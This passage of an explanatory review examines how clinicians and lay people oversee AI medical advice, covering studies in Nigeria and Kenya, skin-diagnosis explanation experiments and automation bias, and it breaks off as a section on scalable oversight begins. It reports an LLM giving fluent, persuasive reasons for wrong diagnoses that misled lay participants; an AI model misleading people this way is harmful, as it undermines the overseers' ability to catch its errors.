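The academic physicians were much more positive about the AI's effect. All had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them reviewed each of the 59 cases, using the on-site physician's notes, the test results and the worker's two plans. The researchers had picked cases in which the on-site physician thought the first plan very harmful or one plan much more harmful than the other. The results therefore don't represent all patients, but they can be used to compare the two groups of doctors.

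| Effect of AI advice (points) | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans risking short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans risking long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Revised plan less harmful, minus original less harmful | +25.4 | −7.1 |

The academic physicians' results were all statistically significant, while none of the on-site physicians' were. With only 59 cases, the on-site results are very uncertain, so the true disagreement could be smaller than it looks. The two groups gave similar answers on long-term harm and disagreed most about which plan was better overall. On short-term harm, their ratings of individual plans agreed barely more often than by chance.

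When the researchers read through the cases, uncontrolled high blood pressure seemed to explain much of the difference. The AI often led workers to do more about it, and the academic physicians expected larger benefits from this than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians had longer training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The on-site physicians had talked to the patients, and may have doubted that someone who came about a sore knee would take blood pressure tablets for years.

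Either group could be right, because the benefit depends on both the risk and whether the patient takes the tablets. To find out which is right, researchers would have to treat patients according to the advice and measure their blood pressure later, because further review of the notes could not settle it.

If the academic physicians were right, some of the advice GPT-5 labelled unhelpful was good, and workers who followed it chose well. The analysis plan included a more direct check, in which the academic physicians would judge whether the AI had made mistakes and whether following all of its recommendations would have improved the worker's revised plan. The working paper doesn't report their answers.

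### Incomplete notes

Some of the AI's bad advice resulted from the worker's own mistakes. The model received only the worker's note, so its reply could not account for a symptom the worker had missed.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made a combined note for each patient, with the worker's diagnosis and plan but the physician's account of the symptoms and examination. They sent this note to the model with the original instructions.

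Advice about laboratory tests improved. Helpful recommendations rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42, so helpful ones now slightly outnumbered unhelpful ones. Advice on prescriptions barely changed. Overall, the AI still made about 1.25 recommendations per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

Even the improvement on tests may overstate the effect of a fuller note. Physicians tend to write down the findings that support their own plan, so their notes may have led the AI towards that plan. The remaining bad advice is also hard to explain, because the physicians' notes may have left things out too, or the model may have interpreted the same facts differently.

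A gap in the note is particularly hard for overseers to catch when they left it themselves. A worker who didn't ask the patient about heavy periods would see nothing odd in a reply that overlooked anaemia. Rereading the reply wouldn't reveal the gap, but a list of questions to ask the patient before consulting the AI might prevent it.

Better judgement by the workers could have helped only where the AI made a useful suggestion. In the preliminary analysis, the two clinicians' plans differed on an average of 3.72 points per patient. AI suggestions addressed 0.32 of these, and workers acted on 0.12. An overseer who accepted every relevant suggestion would therefore have resolved about 9% of the differences, instead of 3%. The later count of 1.98 helpful recommendations per patient suggests that better judgement could have helped more, but many of those recommendations concerned the history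 and examination rather than the treatment.

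## Kenya: clinical officers respond to AI alerts

Clinical officers at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, have used AI advice while treating their own patients, unlike the health workers in Kano. A clinical officer trains for three years, spends a fourth as a supervised intern, and then diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. Clinical officers are therefore probably closer to physicians in expertise than the health workers in Kano were.

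### How AI Consult works

Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the officer's work for mistakes. Since January 2025 it has run in the background. Whenever the officer finishes a main part of the patient's record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record to an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The officer then sees one of three colours. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. The officer has to acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but can still leave the plan as it is.

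Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could test this alert by examining the baby, so she didn't need a specialist's knowledge to act on it.

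The model checks the officer's plan, and the officer has to judge the model's objections. But if the model gives a bad plan a green tick, the officer has little chance of catching the mistake, because a tick comes without reasons.

Penda added the tick after testing showed that, without it, officers kept waiting in case an alert was still coming. Like the control line on a malaria test, the tick shows that the check has run, but it is much weaker evidence that the care is right. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, asked physicians to look for errors in the records and compared the physicians' ratings with the last colour the model gave.

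| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours are informative about diagnosis and treatment, but physicians still found a treatment error in a third of the plans that ended in green. The error rate for laboratory tests and scans was about 30% for all three colours, so the colour was not informative there.

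### Fewer errors in the records

These ratings come from a study of 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda randomly assigned the tool to about half the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other officers it ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those officers would have received. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, scored the records of 5,666 visits on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

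After a month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and examining patients, and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

The paper also gives the number of visits it took to avoid one error, 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. From these one can work out how common errors were:

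reduction in diagnostic errors = 1 ÷ 18.1 = 5.5 percentage points

diagnostic errors without the tool = 5.5 ÷ 0.160 = about 35% of visits.

With the tool, the figure was about 29%. Measured the same way, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that these very high rates, and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors, may have inflated the reported reductions.

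Physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. These disagreements are unlikely to have created the difference between the groups, because the physicians didn't know which officers had the tool. A bigger worry is that they were rating notes, and an officer who writes more can look more careful while treating the patient the same way. By the end of the study, a typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Better notes can't easily explain the whole difference, though, since the physicians also found fewer wrong medicines when officers had the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for Penda.

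Patients whose officer had the tool did not clearly do better. About a week later, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients went elsewhere for help is also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

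### Coaching officers to act on alerts

In the first month the tool had little effect. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was still red, which it called the "left in red" rate. The rate was 35% to 40% for officers who could see the alerts and about the same for those who couldn't. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found most sound, and concluded that officers were missing or ignoring good advice.

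Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Managers and respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool using real cases and coached officers one to one. Penda told each officer their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues', which surprised many of them. It also praised those who used the tool well. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

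The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. The first-month figures are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The reduction in errors with tests did not grow. Coaching probably contributed to the improvements, but nobody tested its effect separately. During the first month, Penda had also sped up the tool and adjusted the alert thresholds, and the officers had gained practice.

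Officers with the tool also began to receive fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for officers without the tool hardly changed. The researchers take this as a sign that officers were learning from the tool, but the officers may partly have learned to write notes that the model rates well. Testing them without the tool, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did with its doctors, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

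An infant who arrived with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after an officer did not follow several red alerts from the model, which recommended giving oxygen and checking the child's breathing again. The officer may have rejected the advice or never seen it. This was early in the first month, when the pop-ups did not always appear and the software did not record whether anyone had acknowledged them. In three other safety reports from officers with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer course, once when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

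The left-in-red rate is a weak target because it measures whether officers accept alerts, not how well they tell good alerts from bad ones. An officer who rightly rejects a bad alert gets a worse score, and one who obeys every alert gets a perfect score. Using the rate as a target may do little harm while nearly all the alerts are right, but it gives officers no reason to look for the wrong ones.

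### A trial that measured patients' health

Four days after that study ended, researchers began a randomised trial at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the results for 103 clinical officers, 52 with the tool and 51 without, and 9,691 patients. This time officers received no extra incentives to follow the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the assistants nor the panel knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

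Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the tool. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

raw odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08.

The odds of failure were 8% higher with the tool before adjustment and 23% lower after it. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. These matter because the researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the tool would look worse in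 the raw figures because of a difference between clinics.

An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic but still looks worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic that saw sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The trial's paper doesn't explain the reversal in its results, but the uneven numbers make this the most likely reason. Differences between individual officers may also have contributed.

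The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from 0.55 to 1.08, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Michigan Public describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but there were more failures with the tool, and only the adjusted odds were lower. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

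The trial found no sign that the tool was dangerous. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it died or were hospitalized, and reviewers attributed none of these cases to the AI. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm.

As in the earlier study, the records improved. The panel reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in several decisions, including prescribing antibiotics for fever, prescribing malaria drugs and diagnosing high blood pressure, though some comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which was more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

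Better decisions may make little difference to most of these patients within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. The comparison group may also have already learned from AI. An earlier version of the tool was available to Penda's officers during 2024, and by September they were using it in nearly half of visits.

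### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice, recorded how far the officer had followed it, and decided whether that choice was justified. The table gives the counts from the paper's flow diagram.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
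| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| *Of which the choice was unjustified* | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel thought 91.8% of the advice safe and 4.2% unsafe. Officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel considered 71.6% of these choices unjustified.

Under-reliance was by far the more common problem. In at least 619 of the 716 unjustified choices, the officer left out some or all of the AI's safe advice, whereas officers followed unsafe advice, fully or partly, 25 times. The 619 is a minimum because the diagram doesn't show directly how many unjustified choices involved safe advice. Only 82 alerts were neutral or unsafe, so at least 716 − 82 = 634 unjustified choices concerned safe advice. Officers followed the advice fully in at most 15 of those, which leaves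 at least 619.

It was more common partly because good advice was. There were 22 safe alerts for every unsafe one, so there were far more chances to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. To see whether officers could tell them apart, one has to compare rates. If following advice partly counts as accepting it,

discrimination = 712 ÷ 918 − 25 ÷ 42 = 77.6% − 59.5% = 18 percentage points.

Officers fully followed 19.6% of the safe advice and 21.4% of the unsafe advice, so discrimination by this measure is −2 points.

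The findings on unsafe advice rest on 42 cases, only 11 of which the panel put in its worst category. The margin of error for the 18-point difference is at least as wide as about 3 to 33 points. Officers may have been somewhat more wary of unsafe advice, but they still acted on more than half of it. The 18-point difference isn't directly comparable with the 4 points in Kano, where the standard was a physician's own plan for the patient.

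The large middle column is also hard to interpret because an alert can include several recommendations. An officer who followed the urgent one and skipped a trivial one would count as partly following the alert, and so would an officer who did the reverse. The panel found 85% of these partial responses unjustified.

The panel's verdicts may also be weak evidence of the officers' reasons. The panel approved of 180 choices to follow advice fully, and officers fully followed safe advice 180 times. It approved of 18 refusals, and officers refused unsafe advice 17 times. The totals could match by coincidence, but they are what one would expect if the panel mostly approved when an officer agreed with its own view of the advice.

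### An earlier study with the opposite pattern

Research on the 2024 version of AI Consult, in which officers had to click a button to ask for advice, seems to point the other way. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations with that version. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115, and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 (58%). The researchers calculate that officers acted on only 22% of beneficial advice.

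The two percentages measure different things. Beneficial advice counted as adopted only if the officer's final note removed or reduced a risk in the first note, whereas harmful advice counted if it appeared in the final note, even if the officer had thought of it first. The researchers reviewed the most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer who changed nothing could therefore count as having adopted harmful advice, but would count as having ignored good advice. Officers made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of consultations, so inertia could explain much of the difference between the percentages.

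The raw counts are consistent with the later trial. Officers kept a potentially harmful plan despite helpful AI guidance in 362 cases, more than five times the number in which they adopted harmful advice.

### Why officers left good advice unused

Time is one likely reason. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves 10 to 12 minutes for each. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for officers without it. The gap was widest in visits where the model ran most often. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The studies may have timed visits differently, but officers who spend no extra time on a visit can't do much about an alert that calls for another examination.

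Alerts can also come too late. Some officers used to write up their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy. Others had already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back.

Penda staff interviewed for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) said that the 2024 version of the system sometimes recommended drugs that weren't available in Kenya or tests their clinics rarely did, and that it departed from national protocols on dehydration and diabetes. It also misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. The later version had more instructions about local care, but one officer complained that it still gave a red alert for injections after the notes had explained that the patient was vomiting everything. False alarms like this can make officers less willing to act on the next alert,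 even though it may be right.

Advice can also be safe without being useful, as when it reminds an officer to do something they have already done. Njeri found the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong, which fits the panel's ratings.

Officers also knew things that the panel, which worked from records, did not. For example, a mother may have promised to bring her child back the next morning, or a patient may have refused a test because of the price. Patients paid cash in about 44% of the visits in the 2025 study, so cost probably mattered to many of them. In Kano, too, physicians who had met the patients and physicians who had only read about them judged the plans differently.

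These are good reasons to reject some alerts, but they probably don't explain most of the unused advice. When Penda fixed the software and coached its officers, the share of visits left in red fell by about half. Coaching doesn't increase the supply of drugs or patients' incomes, so many of the earlier alerts must have gone unresolved for reasons that Penda could change, such as pop-ups that officers hadn't seen or read. Some officers may have cleared an alert just by adding a sentence to the note.

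The 20% of visits still left in red are harder to interpret because the software did not record why officers left them that way. Penda could ask officers to tap a reason whenever they leave an alert red: the drug is out of stock, the patient refused, the examination is already done, or the officer disagrees. A physician could then concentrate on the disagreements, the only cases where the question is whether the officer or the model was right.

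## Skin diagnosis: AI explanations shown to lay people and to doctors

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of skin to 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The researchers used cases with known answers and chose how often the AI would be wrong, whereas in Kenya a panel of physicians had to decide afterwards which of the AI's alerts were sound.

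### Two tasks and four kinds of advice

The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. They read a short guide to the warning signs, such as an irregular border, and practised on two examples. Each person then judged 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

The doctors had a much harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a skin lymphoma. The AI was right in about four out of five cases.

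The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of advice. One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and its confidence level. The other three groups saw the diagnosis with either a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar photographs, or reasons written by an LLM.

A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the researchers told the LLM, GPT-4V, to explain it, listing only criteria it was certain of and adding nothing else. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V therefore gave reasons for a wrong answer, and its instructions did not let it express doubt. A system that could disagree with the diagnosis might mislead people less.

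Some participants answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. Others saw the advice from the start and reconsidered once it had disappeared.

### Lay people followed good and bad advice

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. For melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. In practice, this AI might have saved people some unnecessary visits to a doctor without helping them find more cancers.

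The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Advice | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The LLM's reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss, but the evidence that their effect differed from that of a diagnosis alone is modest. Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself, though a measure combining the two was (p = 0.035).

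The loss was larger than the gain, but this doesn't mean that people found wrong advice more convincing. People can only switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it. Since they were right about 70% of the time unaided, they would have disagreed with about 70% of the AI's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. If the two sets of photographs were equally hard, the net share who switched after reading the LLM's reasons was

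to right advice: 13.4 ÷ 30.3 = 44%

to wrong advice: 21.1 ÷ 69.7 = 30%.

With the diagnosis alone, the figures were 28% and 21%. By this estimate, lay people could sometimes tell good advice from bad, and the LLM's reasons made them about one and a half times as likely to switch, whether the advice was good or bad. If the photographs that fooled the AI were also harder for people, the figures for wrong advice would be higher.

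Anyone who copied the AI every time would have scored 83.3%, well above the 75.8% that people achieved. Deferring was therefore a reasonable way to get a good score, but an overseer who always defers catches none of the AI's mistakes.

The quality of the explanations mattered less than it should have. Three dermatologists rated them. When the AI was right, poor explanations from the LLM still improved accuracy by over 11 points more than poor heat maps did. According to the paper, GPT-4V wrote each explanation once and the researchers did not edit or select them, although Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes the poor explanations as intentional.

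When the AI was wrong, the LLM's reasons also weakened the link between how confident people were and whether they were right. Average confidence rose by about two points with the LLM's reasons, and by about as much with the bare diagnosis. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that people were more confident in their wrong answers when an LLM had helped them. A clinic that relied on its overseers to speak up when unsure would miss many of these errors.

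### The doctors had little accuracy to lose

The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases without AI and in 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them from its errors.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 percentage points, whereas the lay people could have lost almost 70. Doctors who switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one suggested by the AI would also count as unaffected, since their accuracy wouldn't change. To measure this effect, the researchers would have to report how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

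The doctors' scores were low partly because they had only a photograph, without the patient's history or an examination, and because the researchers had chosen conditions that doctors often misdiagnose on darker skin.

The doctors also relied too little on the AI, as the Kenyan clinical officers did. They put the right diagnosis first in only a third of cases, although the AI was right in most of them. When any of their three diagnoses counted, their accuracy rose from 16% to about 60%. Many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

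The doctors' and lay people's results were not directly comparable, so Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied more on the AI, and a larger share of them were "deferential", the researchers' term for participants who were right only when the AI was right.

That definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two photographs wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885), and could count as deferential if the AI had also been wrong about those two. Students who knew less than the doctors would count as deferential more often even if they trusted the AI no more than the doctors did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others).

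### Forming a diagnosis or testing one

In interviews about the study, Xu attributed the difference between the groups to how they used the explanation. A doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and can test the AI's reasons against it. For someone with less experience, Xu said in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanation may become part of the evidence.

In one example from the study, the AI mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, and the LLM explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. The participants' guide listed asymmetry as a warning sign. Lay people did not know how uneven a harmless mole can be, so they could see that this one was somewhat uneven and feel that they had checked the diagnosis.

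The LLM rarely invented features. It usually cited ones that were partly present or hard to judge, and such claims are harder to refute than obvious mistakes. Its explanations also followed the list of warning signs that participants had just learned, so the list gave participants no independent way to check them.

Xu's explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and two of the results don't fit it well. The 21-point loss is measured from lay people's unaided answers, so they had already chosen a diagnosis when it occurred. And the doctors' first diagnosis was usually wrong, so checking the AI's answer against it would often have led them to reject good advice. A diagnosis made beforehand probably helps only if the person had good reasons for it.

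### How far expertise protects

Better evidence comes from tasks the experts can do well. Sánchez describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

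| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong | Discrimination, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

The last column is a minimum because some wrong ratings may also have differed from the AI's suggestion. Experience clearly helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An AI that made this many mistakes soon after a perfect start would be unusual, so the figures may not apply to a real clinic.

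Computer aids can harm experts' performance more than that of less skilled readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study of an older mammogram aid that raised the weakest readers' sensitivity by 1.6 points and lowered that of the six best by 14.5. It also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a tendency to follow advice from anyone.

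In other studies, AI advice harmed experts' judgement much less. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (*Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases, and people with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

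The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a trial of a lung pathology system, pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and lost accuracy in 0.6%, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). This low rate of harm doesn't prove that the pathologists were good at catching errors, because even pathologists who followed every mistake would do little damage if the system made very few.

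### Doctors and LLMs

Less experienced doctors may benefit most from LLMs but also be the most easily misled by them. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that an LLM's suggestions improved less experienced doctors' diagnoses of rare blood diseases but not specialists'. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Teaching doctors about AI may not solve this, because a doctor can know that LLMs make mistakes and still not recognize one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites research suggesting that wrong advice from an LLM can affect even medically trained people who are AI-literate.

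In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when doctors change their minds. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology first answered questions alone. They then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

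The next table covers only cases where the LLM's advice could have changed the result, because either the doctor or the LLM was right at first and the other was wrong.

| Did any source seem to support the LLM? | Doctor wrong, adopted right advice | Doctor right, gave up the right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 points |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 26 points |
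| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 29 points |

Overall, the doctors were fairly good at choosing between their own answer and the LLM's, partly because sources more often seemed to support the LLM when it was right. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors who had been right gave up their own answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random. Doctors who were already persuaded by the LLM's answer may also have been more willing to see support for it.

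### What a first judgement is worth

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but their evidence is mixed. When the AI's advice came first, the share of lay people classed as deferential was about 8 percentage points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among doctors who saw the LLM's reasons, the share was 19 points higher. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group.

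The researchers weakened their claim about showing the AI's suggestion first. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that this led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. In the published abstract, which Stanford University lists, they write only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people may stick too closely to the first answer they see. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also gives no strong reason to insist on one order. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in that trial did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

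Answering first doesn't stop people from changing a right answer. The lay people who lost 21 points had answered first, and so had the dermatology doctors who gave up 17 right answers. A recorded first answer is still useful because it shows that the person disagreed with the AI, even if they later switched to its answer.

How useful that disagreement is depends on the person's accuracy. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the person is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with a wrong AI with probability *a* and with a right AI with probability 1 − *a*. If every disagreement counts as a warning,

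discrimination = *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1.

The table applies this to 600 photographs, of which the AI gets 100 wrong, the same error rate as in the lay people's task.

| Accuracy of first judgement | AI errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50 of 100 | 250 of 500 | 16.7% |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 200 of 500 | 11.8% |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | 150 of 500 | 7.9% |
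| 90% | 90 of 100 | 50 of 500 | 2.2% |

If a person is only guessing, their disagreement with the AI doesn't help find its errors, because the answers they agree on are no safer than the whole set. At 70% accuracy, roughly what the lay people achieved unaided, disagreement would reveal most of the AI's errors, with more than two false alarms for each one. These people were poor at resisting wrong advice, but their first answers still contained useful information. The benefit would be smaller if people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. Xu and colleagues found that their weaknesses differed somewhat, with the AI better at subtle signs of disease and people better at photographs with unusual features.

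The calculation is much less favourable when there are many possible answers. A doctor who names the right skin disease 11.5% of the time would disagree with almost nine in ten of the AI's right answers. Nearly every case would produce a warning, so the clinic would learn very little from the warnings.

An overseer with no basis for a diagnosis could record facts instead. A lay person may not know what a melanoma looks like but may know that a mole has grown or started to bleed, which a single photograph can't show. Those facts would give the overseer evidence independent of the AI to compare with its answer. The skin study, in which participants judged strangers' moles, didn't test this.

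### Confidence, explanations and alternatives

The study can't show whether displaying the AI's confidence helps, because even the group without explanations saw it. That group still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the display was not enough to protect them.

Withholding the LLM's reasons would have made lay people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasons added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same for AI systems of different accuracy, the reasons would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 58% of the time:

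6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) = 58%.

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. Even with an AI that is right five times out of six, the reasons would do more harm than good if each additional mistake did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as each additional right answer did good. Missing a melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that such experiments also leave out what happens next. For example, wrong advice may lead a clinician to order a test or follow-up visit that reveals the mistake.

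For doctors, the case for withholding explanations is weaker. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the LLM's reasons and 25.8 with the diagnosis alone, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The reasons also seemed to make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Some explanations may help specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports better diagnoses with an AI whose explanations resemble a dermatologist's.

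*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons, because the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer. That is a good objection to treating the reasons as a record of the model's reasoning. It applies less to reasons that a user can check independently, such as a measured breathing rate.

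Zewe describes another approach, in which users give their own hypothesis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The study didn't test this, but the doctors' lists offer some support for it, because the AI helped doctors include the right diagnosis much more often than it led them to put it first. A longer list is useful to a doctor who can order a test to choose between the possibilities, but a lay person given three plausible diagnoses, each with a fluent explanation, may be no better able to choose among them than to judge a single one.

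## Experiments in which non-experts supervise stronger language models

Developers of language models have a problem like the health worker's. They train and test models partly using people's ratings, but the models' answers increasingly draw on knowledge that the raters lack. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would still work in this situation. Many of their experiments use exam questions, reading tests or factual claims with known answers, so that the researchers can count how often an overseer accepts something false.

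### Sandwiching

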